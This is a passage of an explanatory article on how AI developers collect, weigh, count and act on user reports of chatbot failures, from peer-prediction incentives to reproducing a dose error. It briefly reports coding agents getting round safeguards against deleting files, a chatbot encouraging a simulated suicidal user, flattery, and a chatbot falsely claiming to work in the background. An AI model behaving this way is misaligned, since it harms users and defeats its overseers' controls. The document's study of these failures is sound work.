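A developer can give more weight to people whose earlier reports were correct. One simple formula for the weight is (1 + c)/(5 + n), where n is the number of reports someone has filed and c is the number the developer confirmed. A newcomer starts with a weight of 20%. Someone with eight confirmed reports out of ten has 60%, and someone with none out of ten has about 7%.

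The constants keep one lucky or unlucky report from deciding the weight given to a person's reports. They don't solve the larger problem that most users will never build up a record. The parent would start at 20% and stay there, while a professional tester with a trivial complaint might get an answer first. Correct reports of faults that are hard to reproduce would also lower the reporter's weight.

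Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025), in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, simulated an authority that receives more reports about AI than it can handle. Dealing with the highest-priority reports first reduced serious risks more effectively, but it could neglect problems reported by the wider public. That neglect could reinforce itself, because people who got no response stopped reporting and the authority then saw even less of their problems. The simulation can't show whether experts deserve priority, because the researchers assumed that experts report more damaging problems.

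Attackers can also exploit track records. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) proposes giving careful raters more influence, and acknowledges that someone could rate honestly for a long time and then use the influence they gained on a few targets. Coordinated groups could also change the consensus that the system uses to judge everyone else. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) found that coordinated raters could suppress every helpful note with a particular slant once they made up about 20% of all raters.

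These problems are smaller if the developer uses a person's record only to decide which reports to read first. It can also reserve some staff time for newcomers' reports and judge records by the faults engineers have confirmed rather than by what other users say.

### Audits and suspensions

To find out what its filter misses, the developer can have staff investigate a random sample of rejected reports. In the earlier example, 20 of the 9,330 rejected reports are true. A sample of 300 has slightly less than a 50% chance of including at least one of them, and the developer would need to check about 1,300 for a 95% chance. Large audits are expensive, so it makes sense to sample more heavily from reports of severe harm.

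Audits don't directly exclude anyone, but staff should not treat failure to answer questions as proof of dishonesty, because some people will have deleted the conversation or may not want to discuss it again. Staff can also use audits to check whether the filter rejects too many reports from a particular group, such as people who write in a certain language.

Article 23 of the EU's Digital Services Act is a good model for dealing with people who repeatedly abuse the reporting channel. It requires online platforms, such as social networks, to warn people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded complaints, and then to stop processing their complaints for a reasonable period. The platform must assess each case individually, considering the number of unfounded complaints, their share of all the person's complaints, the seriousness of the abuse and, where possible, the person's intention. It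 must also explain its policy in its terms and conditions, with examples.

A chatbot developer could copy most of this. It should suspend only the person's reports and leave their account open, so that nobody loses a tool they need for work because they complained too often. "Manifestly unfounded" is a much stricter standard than "not confirmed". Brooks wrote to OpenAI several times about tractor beams and a threat to the world, and a careless reviewer could have suspended him as a nuisance.

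Suspensions won't stop a determined attacker who opens new accounts, as Stenberg found with bans. He also tried public ridicule, which LWN says worked to some degree but not well enough. Ridicule would be a poor choice for a chatbot's users, because it might humiliate someone who was trying to help but had been misled by an AI tool. Suspended users should still be able to report an immediate danger to somebody's life to the developer.

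### Peer prediction

All these checks require someone to find out whether a report is true. Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, rewards people based on how their reports compare with other people's, without checking the facts.

Paying users simply for agreeing with each other can encourage them to lie. Suppose a developer asks users whether a chatbot's answer about medicine was wrong, and 20% usually say yes. A user who did see a wrong answer might put the chance that another user saw one too at 40%, which leaves a 60% chance that the other user will answer "fine". If the developer pays $1 for every match, the first user can expect 40 cents for telling the truth and 60 cents for lying.

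One form of peer prediction corrects this by paying more for agreement on an unusual answer. It divides the $1 by how common the answer is, so a match on "wrong" pays $5 and a match on "fine" pays $1.25. The user who saw a wrong answer can now expect $2 for saying so (40% of $5) and only 75 cents for saying "fine" (60% of $1.25). A user who saw a correct answer thinks there is a 15% chance that the other user saw a wrong one, and so can expect about $1.06 for saying "fine" and 75 cents for saying "wrong". Both users can therefore expect to earn more by reporting honestly if everyone else does.

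If people coordinate, however, they can all answer "wrong" and collect $5 each. The developer could keep updating its estimate of how common each answer is. The payment would then fall to $1 once everybody answered "wrong", but the group would already have profited. Later versions subtract the agreement that occurs between answers to unrelated questions, so giving the same answer every time earns nothing. People can still agree to judge by something irrelevant but easy to see, such as length, and call every long answer wrong.

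The method also fails when one person knows something that others don't. A court interpreter who notices a mistranslated legal term will disagree with users who can't read the language, and she will earn less even though she is right. If most people enjoy flattery, they will agree that a flattering answer was fine. Chatbot conversations are also usually private and different from each other, so there may be no second report to compare.

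Alice Gao, James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown argued in 2016 that occasional checks against the truth can give people better incentives than peer prediction. A developer can often make such checks, because it has the conversation and can consult a pharmacist or an interpreter. Peer prediction is better suited to paid panels in which several people judge the same answers, with random audits to catch collusion. The developer shouldn't use it to decide whether to believe an unexpected report.

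### Cheap entry, costly consequences

None of these defences works well alone, and applying all of them when someone submits a report would exclude many honest people. It is better to make reporting easy and require more evidence as the consequences of a report become more serious.

| Consequence | What the developer should require first |
|---|---|
| Storing the report and sending a receipt | A description of what went wrong |
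| A person reads it | A claim of serious harm, a pass from the filter or selection for an audit |
| An engineer investigates | A matching conversation, several independent reports or one detailed and plausible account |
| A public warning or a temporary return to an older model | Strong evidence of serious harm and a decision by a responsible employee |
| A permanent change to training or to the rules on refusals | A confirmed fault, tests for side effects and approval by a responsible employee |
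| Suspending a reporter | Repeated and obvious abuse, a warning and a chance to appeal |

Raw reports should never change the model automatically. If 1,000 complaints were enough to make a chatbot refuse a subject, a group could silence discussion of it by filing 1,000 complaints. Sincere reports can also recommend the wrong fix, as happened with the reversed finding sent to curl.

The main drawback of this rule is delay, which could be dangerous if a new version has started telling people to stop taking their medicine. But when reports of severe harm rise suddenly, software can safely page an employee with the authority to withdraw the update. That employee could withdraw it that night, before anyone has fully explained the fault.

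The rule also applies to ratings. Before training on them, a developer should limit how many ratings any account or suspicious group can contribute on one subject. Limiting their share of the whole dataset would protect less, since 100 poisoned ratings had a large effect among 10,000 ordinary ones. The developer should also ask the model open-ended questions about heavily rated subjects before and after training, because a general knowledge test may not show that one fact has changed.

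## Counting reports to tell a pattern from noise

Suppose that, after a developer has dealt with false and duplicate reports, 60 people have reported wrong doses this month, up from 30 last month. The chatbot may be making the mistake twice as often. But perhaps twice as many parents asked about doses, or parents became twice as likely to report a mistake. The developer can't tell which of these happened from the count alone.

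The developer can divide the number of reports by the number of conversations its chatbot held, but it should count only conversations on the topic of the reports. In a bad flu season, questions about children's medicine might double while overall use barely changes. Dividing reports on that topic by all conversations would then make the chatbot look twice as dangerous, even if its answers were no worse. An outside organisation usually has no usage figures, and without further investigation, neither it nor the developer knows what share of problems users report.

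Some reporting systems hardly look for patterns. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the company concerned, which has to respond. A bank could therefore answer a thousand complaints about the same problem without anyone asking what caused it. Dai and colleagues write in their proposal for aggregated individual reporting that they know of no enforcement action or legislation that came from analysing these complaints together, although academics have found worrying trends in them.

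### How vaccine and drug monitoring copes

Staff who monitor the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System look for side effects that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine. They need a baseline because some people would have fallen ill without the vaccine. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* that the most common baseline is the past rate of the symptom, sometimes for each subgroup separately. For myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, the highest rate in one set of expected rates was two cases per million doses. A reported rate above the baseline leads to more research but doesn't by itself show that the vaccine is responsible.

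A chatbot developer has a similar problem, because some people develop delusions for reasons unrelated to chatbots. Among hundreds of millions of users, this will happen to some every month, and their relatives may reasonably suspect the chatbot. The most practical baseline is probably how often people reported delusions in users of the developer's earlier models.

Drug regulators often don't know how many people have taken a drug, so they compare reports about it with reports about other drugs. The proportional reporting ratio is the share of a drug's reports that mention a side effect, divided by the share of other drugs' reports that mention it. The table applies the ratio to an invented example in which a developer compares a new model with its older ones.

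| | New model | Older models |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 600 | 2,000 |
| Reports of reinforced delusions | 30 | 20 |
| Delusions as a share of reports | 5% | 1% |
| Conversations | 300 million | 200 million |
| Delusion reports per 100 million conversations | 10 | 10 |

The ratio is 5% divided by 1%, or 5. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.9 to 8.7, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. A common rule in drug monitoring treats a ratio of 2 or more as a signal worth investigating if there are at least three cases and a statistical test shows that chance is an unlikely explanation.

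But a ratio of 5 doesn't prove that the new model reinforces delusions more often than the older models do. The last row of the table shows that people reported delusions equally often per conversation for the new and older models. The ratio is high because users had far fewer other complaints about the new model, perhaps because the developer had fixed an annoying bug. Conversely, if a login problem had produced another 2,400 complaints about the new model, delusions would make up only 1% of its reports and the ratio would fall to 1.

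The ratio is more reliable than the rate per conversation when people become more willing to report everything. If users of the new model reported all kinds of failure twice as readily, the 30 and the 600 would both double, so the rate per conversation would double but the ratio would stay at 5. A developer should therefore calculate both the ratio and the rate, and investigate when they disagree. Even if both rise, the cause may be that lonely or unwell people preferred the new model, or that a news story about delusions appeared in the week of its release.

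### Which users suffer most

A failure can also be concentrated in one group of users. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* proposes a way to find such groups when nobody knows exactly how readily people report. The method tests whether a group's share of the reports is more than β times its share of all users.

A group may be over-represented because its members suffer more harm, or because they file more reports for the same amount of harm. The two effects multiply:

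share of reports ÷ share of users = relative risk × relative readiness to report

The relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the rate for all users. The relative readiness is the group's number of reports per case of harm, divided by the same figure for all users. Multiplying the two gives the group's rate of reports divided by the rate for all users. If this product is at least β and the relative readiness is at most b, the relative risk must be at least β/b.

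Suppose Portuguese speakers make up 8% of a chatbot's users and the test shows that they send at least 14% of its reports, so β is 1.75. If they file at most 1.25 times as many reports per failure as other users do on average (b ≤ 1.25), their relative risk is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4, meaning they encounter the failure at least 40% more often than the average user. If b could be as high as 1.75, the bound would fall to 1, and their greater readiness to report could explain the whole difference. The developer can't determine b from the reports alone and has to assume a value or estimate it from other evidence.

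The researchers also derive a bound on how often a group suffers harm in absolute terms. Let t be the reporting rate of group members who suffered harm and f the rate of those who didn't, both as multiples of the average reporting rate in the whole population. The share of the group that suffers harm is then at least (β − f)/(t − f). With β at 1.5, t at 2 and f at 1, at least half the group must have suffered harm. These values would rarely fit a chatbot, because most users have nothing to report and those who do will report far more often than average. If t were 501 and the other values stayed the same, the bound would be only 0.1%.

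Besides demographic groups, the researchers suggest grouping patients by the batch of medicine they received, which could expose a manufacturing fault. A chatbot developer could similarly group users by model version, app or language. It already has this information, but would have to ask people for their race or age, and some would stop filling in the form.

### Testing while reports arrive

A developer should act as soon as it has enough evidence, so it will want to repeat the test whenever new reports arrive. But an ordinary significance test has its stated false-alarm rate only if the developer runs the test once. If a developer repeats a test with a 5% false-alarm rate ten times as data accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 19%, and if it never stops checking, it will eventually get a false alarm.

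The method that did best overall in the researchers' experiments avoids this by treating the test as a series of bets. For example, a gambler might start with $1 and bet that Portuguese speakers send more than 14% of the reports. With a moderate stake, each report from a Portuguese speaker multiplies the gambler's money by 1.43, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.93. If the true share is exactly 14%, the average multiplier is 0.14 × 1.43 + 0.86 × 0.93 = 1, so the gambler can't expect to make money.

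Ville's inequality shows that the chance of the $1 ever growing to $10 is then at most 10%, however long the gambler plays. The developer can therefore check after every report and raise an alarm at $10, with at most a 10% chance of ever raising a false alarm. The full method also adjusts the stake after each report to reach a decision sooner.

Testing more groups creates more opportunities for false alarms, so the threshold rises in proportion to the number of groups, reaching $290 for 29 groups. The higher threshold adds less delay than it might seem to, because the gambler's money grows exponentially if a group really is over-represented. If Portuguese speakers actually sent 20% of the reports, the gambler would typically need about 170 reports to reach $10 and about 420 to reach $290.

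### Results on vaccines and mortgages

The researchers tested the method on reports of myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination, which doctors now know to be a particular risk for young men. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and replayed the reports in the order they arrived. With β at 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on March 23, 2021. It flagged boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on May 8. Raising β to 3 delayed the first alarm by only about two weeks and the second by about one week.

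Later analyses of the reports confirmed the pattern, so continuous testing might have found it sooner. But the researchers already knew which side effect to look for, although they suggest that someone at the time could have identified it from case studies doctors published in early 2021. They also had to estimate how many young men had been vaccinated by multiplying separate figures for age and sex.

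The mortgage test, which was harder, used 2019 data on about 183,000 applicants to three large US lenders. The researchers divided the applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age, and counted a rejection as harm if the applicant had a healthy ratio of debt to income. No reports existed, so the researchers simulated them. In one version, rejected applicants with healthy ratios were the most likely to report, and in another they were the least likely. The table gives average results for the betting test over 100 random orderings of the reports.

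| β | Who reports most | Reports before the first alarm | True relative risk of the flagged group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 |
| 1.2 | Applicants with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 |
| 1.8 | Applicants with healthy finances | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| 1.8 | Applicants with poor finances | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The test found groups with a high true risk even when most reports came from people who hadn't suffered the harm. A small increase in β made the test much slower, and in one of the 100 orderings behind the third row it raised no alarm within 40,000 reports. A quicker test did worse when β was 1.6 and most reports were unfounded. It raised an alarm after 271 reports on average, but the groups it flagged had a risk only 5% above average.

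The simulations also show that a b of 1.25 can be too optimistic. When applicants with poor finances reported most, one group filed 2.7 times as many reports per case of harm as the population did. With b at 2.7 and β at 1.8, the formula guarantees only that the relative risk is at least 0.67, so the group could still be safer than average. The method did better in practice than this guarantee, but a developer that doesn't know the truth can't count on that. It should treat an alarm as a reason to examine the group's conversations, not as proof of discrimination.

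### What distorts the counts

Even when nobody is coordinating reports, ordinary changes in behaviour can produce a false pattern or hide a real one.

Publicity leads people to report problems they would previously have kept to themselves. After a newspaper story about chatbots and delusions, a reader may recognise what happened to her brother three months ago and report it. The developer can check for this by sorting reports by conversation date instead of report date. If the story appeared in June and most of the new reports concern conversations from March, the model probably hasn't got worse. Publicity also makes people more alert to new failures, so staff should compare random samples of conversations from before and after the story.

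Groups that rarely report problems are harder to deal with because their silence looks like satisfaction, even though they may suffer the most. In a Mozilla study of YouTube, volunteers used a browser extension to report recommended videos they regretted watching. According to Dai and colleagues, the study found that the problem was worst for people who didn't speak English. A reporting channel that worked only in English would have missed many of them.

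A developer can check for groups that underreport failures by having reviewers examine equal-sized random samples of each group's conversations. Suppose they find the same failure in ten of 1,000 English conversations and ten of 1,000 Bengali ones, but English speakers send eight times as many reports per conversation. The model fails this way about equally often in both languages, and English speakers are about eight times as likely to report it. The developer could use this estimate when choosing b or give more weight to Bengali reports, but weighting can't reveal a failure that no Bengali speaker has reported.

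One person who files many reports can make their own experience look like a trend. A simple check is to count people instead of reports. If one user had filed 15 of the 30 delusion reports in the earlier example, counting that person once would leave 16 reports out of 586, and the ratio would fall from 5 to about 2.7. The check may change little if few people report heavily. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), a study of that Reddit forum, analysed posts by 89,346 people, who wrote 1.5 posts each on average. Only 32 of them wrote more than 50. The developer should still look at who its heavy reporters are before discounting them, since one may be a clinician reporting on behalf of many patients.

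Changes to the reporting form can immediately alter the figures. If the developer adds a category called "encouraged false beliefs", users will choose it for some reports they would previously have filed under "other". The safest check is to keep showing the old form to a random share of users for a few weeks. If 1% of reports on the old form and 4% on the new one concern delusions during the same week, the form explains the difference. If the developer has already replaced the old form, it can use one program to classify the written descriptions in both old and new reports.

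### Looking beyond people who report

These checks don't show what happened to people who never report, unless staff look at their conversations. Anthropic's clustering tool, Clio, can show how many conversations concern medicine or loneliness, which gives the developer a better denominator for report rates than total use.

However, Clio doesn't show which answers were wrong. To protect privacy, it also leaves out groups with too few users, so a failure that affects only a few people may never appear. Staff see summaries instead of conversations, but a model still has to process what people wrote.

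OpenAI has tried to find failures through users' reactions. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes using AI models to search past ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood got worse. The models then assess whether ChatGPT caused the change, quote their evidence and rate the severity from 0 to 7. The system groups similar cases so that staff can see patterns.

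Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to break the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, so worsening mood can help find failures without the user having to report them. In one conversation, ChatGPT wrote spreadsheet code that deleted whole rows when the user may have wanted to clear only some cells, and the user was surprised and annoyed to lose all their data. In another, ChatGPT promised to work in the background, which it couldn't do, and the user waited for hours.

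The method doesn't depend entirely on users recognising a fault. Sheahan says some of the problems seemed imperceptible to users. The judges also reproduced known differences between models, such as complaints that GPT-5 was less warm than GPT-4o. Newer judges agreed more closely with human experts on severity and found more of the real problems. That comparison used a test set with unusually many bad conversations, so it doesn't show how many false alarms the judges would raise in ordinary use.

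Searching only conversations in which the user's mood worsens would still miss most failures if failures are common elsewhere. Suppose the user's mood worsens in 500 of 10,000 conversations, and the AI breaks the rules in 2% of those and 1% of the rest. The search would cover 10 violations and miss 95. Flattery would be especially easy to miss, because it tends to improve the user's mood.

OpenAI analysed only conversations from people whose settings allow it to use their data to improve its models. This respects users' choices, but people who discuss illness or abuse may be more likely to opt out, and the results can't show whether those who opt out encounter different failures. Judging someone's emotional state also seems more intrusive than sorting conversations by subject, even if no employee reads them.

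### What public posts can add

People outside the company can't search private conversations, but they can study what users publish. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* covers 137,154 posts from December 2022 to November 2025. The researchers used a program that finds recurring themes without a preset list, then had a language model label the posts. Posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7% in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. Posts about attachment or companionship rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025.

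The researchers replayed the posts through a monitoring system that uses the same kind of continuous testing as the vaccine study. It would have raised an alert about therapy on October 29, 2024, almost six months before OpenAI released the flattering update to GPT-4o.

However, the researchers chose the theme by hand, already knowing that it mattered. An alert about gratitude towards ChatGPT would have come at about the same time, and they acknowledge that people might not have seen its importance. When they used only themes that the program had learned from the first 16 weeks of posts, no test raised an alert, because its description of therapy fitted later posts poorly. A developer that monitors reports this way needs to update its categories and have someone read examples from each.

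The forum also shows that usage alone can be a misleading measure of a problem. In the week after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, 1,332 posts complained about the new model, the loss of GPT-4o or missing conversations. At least 30.5% of them involved therapy, companionship or a similar emotional connection, whereas an OpenAI study had found that only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or social and emotional issues. The researchers see the gap as evidence of how much this use mattered to people. But users who were emotionally attached to ChatGPT had an unusually strong reason to post that week, so the 30.5% figure doesn't show what share of all users they were.

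Because the researchers measured shares of posts, a rise in one subject could make another appear to decline, as the login complaints hid the delusions in the earlier example. They checked the total number of posts, and it didn't follow the trends they reported. They couldn't correct for who uses Reddit, where young, white and educated men are over-represented. To protect people who had posted about their mental health, they mostly invented example posts instead of quoting real ones.

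In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience used public posts to look for a rarer kind of failure, scheming, which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its developers or users don't share. They searched the social network X for posts with screenshots of AI systems misbehaving or links to the conversations. Software screened more than 183,420 posts and scored the evidence out of nine. After removing duplicates, the researchers counted 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 that scored at least five.

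The researchers also counted behaviour related to scheming, such as openly ignoring a direct instruction, so many of these incidents weren't full scheming. They observed coding agents getting round safeguards against deleting files, and users losing important files as a result. They found no catastrophic incidents.

The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold from the first month to the last. To check whether people were just talking about the subject more, the researchers counted posts that discussed scheming, which rose 1.7-fold. If incident reports grow in proportion to discussion, that leaves a further increase of about 2.9 times to explain. AI agents may have become more likely to misbehave, but people may also have used them much more during those six months. Without the number of tasks that agents performed, the posts can't show whether the average task became riskier.

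A link to a conversation is better evidence than a screenshot because the user can't alter the text, but screenshots can show agents working outside a chatbot. Shaffer Shane and colleagues removed names and account numbers before reviewing posts and used only language models that don't keep the material for training. They defend analysing the posts by arguing that people shared them to raise concern. This is reasonable, though someone who posts a funny screenshot may not expect a research institute to analyse it.

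### Estimating what goes unreported

A developer that has both reports and conversations can estimate the reporting rate. Staff can learn from the reports what the failure looks like, then look for it in a random sample that includes people who never complained. Suppose they examine 1 million of the new model's 300 million conversations and confirm 40 cases of reinforced delusions. That suggests about 12,000 cases overall, with a range of roughly 8,600 to 16,300 to allow for chance. The 30 reports would then represent about one case in 400.

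Staff can't read a million conversations, so a program would have to select likely cases first. If it wrongly selected one in every 10,000 harmless conversations, it would add about 100 false cases to the 40 real ones. Counting all 140 would make the problem look 3.5 times as large as it is, so someone has to read each one. Most of the people in these conversations never reported anything, and some were probably at a very low point. The developer should use only conversations from people who have agreed to such research, and accept that the estimate may not apply to everyone else.

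The program will also miss cases, particularly delusions that develop over several conversations, so the true total is probably higher than estimated and the reporting rate lower.

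## Turning reports into fixes and new red-team tests

Counting reports may convince a developer that a fault is real, but engineers still have to find the cause and show that a fix works. Suppose the parent of the feverish toddler reports the wrong dose through the app, which attaches the conversation number. The parent explains that the toddler's weight of 26 was in pounds, but hasn't tried to reproduce the mistake.

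### Containing the danger

A reviewer opens the conversation, recalculates the dose from the weight given at the start and sees that the chatbot's answer was 2.2 times the correct dose. Nobody knows the cause yet, but the reviewer has enough evidence to call the employee on duty, who adds a temporary instruction to the live product requiring the chatbot to ask for a child's weight, including the unit, before giving any dose. Going back to an older model would be more drastic and might bring back faults that engineers had already fixed.

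Before the instruction takes effect, engineers save a copy of the model, standing instructions, app code and settings that the parent used. Otherwise, the temporary measure would hide the fault from the people looking for it. Anthropic had a similar problem in 2026, when an unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed its reasoning suppressed the forgetting bug in most of the sessions that staff tested.

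### Why one failed attempt proves little

An engineer replays the whole conversation 20 times in the saved version and gets the right dose every time. That isn't enough to close the case as "could not reproduce", because if the failure appears in 5% of runs, the chance that 20 runs all miss it is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

| Share of runs that fail | Chance that 20 runs all miss it | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
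|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.1% | 9 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 |

A single test can miss even a common failure. Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), an investigation first published by The Observer, describes a test in which Luke Nicholls, a doctoral researcher, simulated a user with worsening delusions. When the user brought up suicide, the chatbot Grok invited him to act. The researchers ran the same prompt five times, and four of the answers were similarly encouraging, while one was not.

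Programs that search for software flaws vary in the same way. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether AI models could find 95 known vulnerabilities. On average, one pass found 68% of what four identical passes found together.

The repeated runs also have to be separate attempts. If the engineer sets the model's temperature (which controls how random its word choices are) to zero, 20 runs may produce the same answer 20 times. The engineer therefore keeps the parent's settings and runs the conversation 200 times. Ten runs give a wrong dose, which suggests a failure rate of 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 9%.

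### Finding the cause

The fault could be in the model, its standing instructions, a tool such as a dose calculator, or the app's code. The engineer changes one of these at a time and repeats the 200 runs.

| What the engineer changes | Wrong doses in 200 runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 |
| Removes the standing instructions, one line at a time | 7 to 13 for each line |
| Replaces the dose calculator with a simpler one | 9 |
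| Sends the model every original message, bypassing the app | 0 |
| Uses the app but adds "pounds" to its summary of earlier messages | 0 |
| Uses only summaries that leave out the unit | 188 |

To save computing power, the app replaces old messages with a summary. About one summary in 20 gives the weight as "weight: 26" without a unit, and the model nearly always treats it as kilograms. At a 5% failure rate, 200 correct answers in a row would happen by chance less than once in 28,000 attempts, so the fourth test is strong evidence that the app is causing the problem. The last two tests confirm this by removing the fault and bringing it back. The model's behavior is also partly responsible, because it could have asked which unit the parent meant.

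Anthropic used the same technique on Claude Code, removing lines from the standing instructions to measure the effect of each. Its investigation also connected complaints that had seemed unrelated. Some users said Claude had become forgetful, while others said they were reaching their usage limits too quickly. Anthropic believes one bug caused both, because each time the software discarded Claude's reasoning, it also had to reprocess text it would otherwise have stored.

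If the model had also failed with the original messages, the engineer would have had to look at its training, where causes are harder to trace. For example, after OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overly familiar, and the company started an investigation. According to Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us*, a safety researcher who kept seeing the words "goblin" and "gremlin" suggested including them in the investigation. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release, but OpenAI apparently didn't think this was a serious problem.

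Months later, the model was mentioning goblins more often and more employees were reporting it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had unintentionally given high rewards to metaphors about creatures. GPT-5.5's training had begun before anyone spotted the cause, as PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* explains. OpenAI limited the mentions by telling the model not to bring up goblins, raccoons or pigeons unless they were relevant, but removing the cause required a change in training.

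### Variations by the red team

The engineer gives the red team the parent's conversation and the cause of the problem, which is that summaries lose details. With only the conversation, the testers might try other children's weights. Because they know the cause, they can look for other details that would be dangerous to lose. They test temperatures without Celsius or Fahrenheit specified, medicines the user has stopped taking, and families with two sick children.

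In this invented case, they also test allergies. In three of 200 long conversations, the summary leaves out a child's penicillin allergy, and the chatbot later doesn't warn against a penicillin antibiotic. No user had reported this failure, and it could be more dangerous than the original one.

Using different testers may help more than repeating the search with one tester. In *HoF-Bench*, one pass by each of the four best models found an expected 68 vulnerabilities, compared with 65 for four passes by the strongest model. Twelve passes by three inexpensive models found 70 at about half the cost of the strongest model's four passes. These models searched computer code, so the gain could be larger or smaller for faults in conversation.

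### Repair, regression test and reply

Engineers change the summary so that it keeps units and allergies, and they train the model to ask when a unit is missing. They then rerun the parent's conversation on a test copy without the temporary instruction, since that instruction could make a useless repair look successful. A repair that did nothing would still have a 36% chance of giving 20 correct answers in a row. After 600 correct answers, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.5%. They also check that the chatbot hasn't started asking about units when the user has already given them.

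The next step is a regression test, a test kept permanently to check that the failure hasn't returned. Here it makes sense to have two:

- A fast test checks that summaries keep units and allergies. It runs whenever somebody changes the app's code.
- A slower test holds the long conversation 60 times before each release, and a program recalculates every dose. If the failure came back at its old rate, this would catch it about 95% of the time.

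The slower test uses invented names and new weights each time. This protects the family's privacy and prevents the model from passing because it memorised one answer during training. Both tests should fail when engineers run them on the saved faulty version. If they don't, they are probably measuring something else.

Anthropic ran a similar check on its automated code reviewer, which had missed the bug that made Claude forget. When given access to all the relevant code, the reviewer found the bug in the old change using Opus 4.7 but not using Opus 4.6. The check was easier than ordinary review in one respect, because the engineers already knew which change to examine.

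In an engineering guide published in January 2026, Anthropic describes how teams without tests wait for complaints, reproduce each fault by hand, fix it and hope that nothing else has got worse.

Finally, the developer tells the parent what went wrong and which version fixes it, and asks them to write again if they see another wrong dose. The developer should also search its stored conversations for other families who received a dose based on a faulty summary, because they may still be relying on it and most of them won't have reported anything.

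### Traffic in both directions

Wilinski and Balocco (2025) worked on Zapier Agents, an AI product that automates office tasks from users' descriptions. They use feedback from users to find failures and unfamiliar uses, then turn these into tests and product changes. According to AI Engineer's transcript of their talk, they recommend recording each run in the format the live product uses, including the responses from outside tools. A test can then replay those responses instead of, for example, sending a customer's email again.

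Descript, which makes video-editing software, built replayable tests from real users' projects. *Evals for subjective, stateful agents* (Zhu and Arasanipalai, 2026) reports that the tests measure quality, cost and errors within six hours of a model change, and that the company later began using signs of user dissatisfaction to guide development. Both accounts come from the people who built the systems, and neither measures how many failures the tests prevented. Anthropic's account of the Claude Code faults doesn't mention whether Anthropic turned any user reports into permanent tests.

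Red teams can also include users. One tester told Ren and colleagues that his company recruited "high-quality users" and placed them among its professional red teamers. But the users' job was to be disruptive, so they may have been no better than the professionals at finding mistakes in a friendly conversation about a sick child.

The red team should also share its findings with triage staff. Suppose testers find that a chatbot sometimes claims to have sent an email when the email tool has failed. A support agent who doesn't know this may respond to "my landlord never got the message" with advice about spam folders, instead of recognising a possible fault and asking for the conversation. For each release, the red team could write a page that describes known weaknesses as a user would experience them and names the person to call. The page needn't explain how to attack the system.

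Another tester in the study by Ren and colleagues wrote up his simulated attacks and shared the problems he found with the relevant departments. Findings like these should also go to the people who read user complaints, even when the finding is only a suspicion. Before OpenAI released the update that made GPT-4o flatter users, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the flattery, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Sharing a warning like that with support staff could prepare them for the first complaints, even if the release went ahead.

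Repeated exchanges matter because any single round can miss a flaw. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), a theoretical paper, treats automated tests, human red teams and incidents after release as sources that miss different flaws. If a surviving flaw has at least a probability q_t of being found and repaired in round t, its chance of surviving n rounds is at most (1 − q_1)(1 − q_2)…(1 − q_n). With a 10% chance each month, no more than 8% of such flaws should survive two years. But if attention declines and the chance halves every month, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the formula guarantees only that the survival rate will eventually fall to about 81%.

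### Estimating the flaws nobody has found

The overlap between what red teams and users find can give a rough estimate of how many flaws remain. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking the fish in one catch, releasing them, and counting how many marked fish appear in a second catch.

Suppose red-teaming found 60 flaws, users found 40, and 12 of these are the same. If the users' flaws are a fair sample of all flaws, the red team has found 12 out of every 40, or 30%. Its 60 flaws would then be 30% of the total:

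60 × 40 ÷ 12 = 200

The two groups have found 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 different flaws, which leaves 112 unseen. A common correction for small samples, which *Context Engineering* (2026) applies to software review, adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result. The corrected total is about 191, and the correction still works when the groups have no flaws in common. Chance alone gives this estimate a 95% confidence interval of about 117 to 265.

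The larger uncertainty comes from the assumption that finding a flaw one way does not change the chance of finding it the other way. In the table, three very different systems would all be expected to produce the same counts of 60, 40 and 12.

| Where the flaws are | True total | Red team finds | Users find | Expected overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 in everyday use, 80 under attack | 140 | 12 + 48 | 30 + 10 | 6 + 6 |
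| All equally easy to find | 200 | 60 | 40 | 12 |
| 100 easy to find, 550 hard | 650 | 40 + 20 | 29 + 11 | 11.6 + 0.4 |

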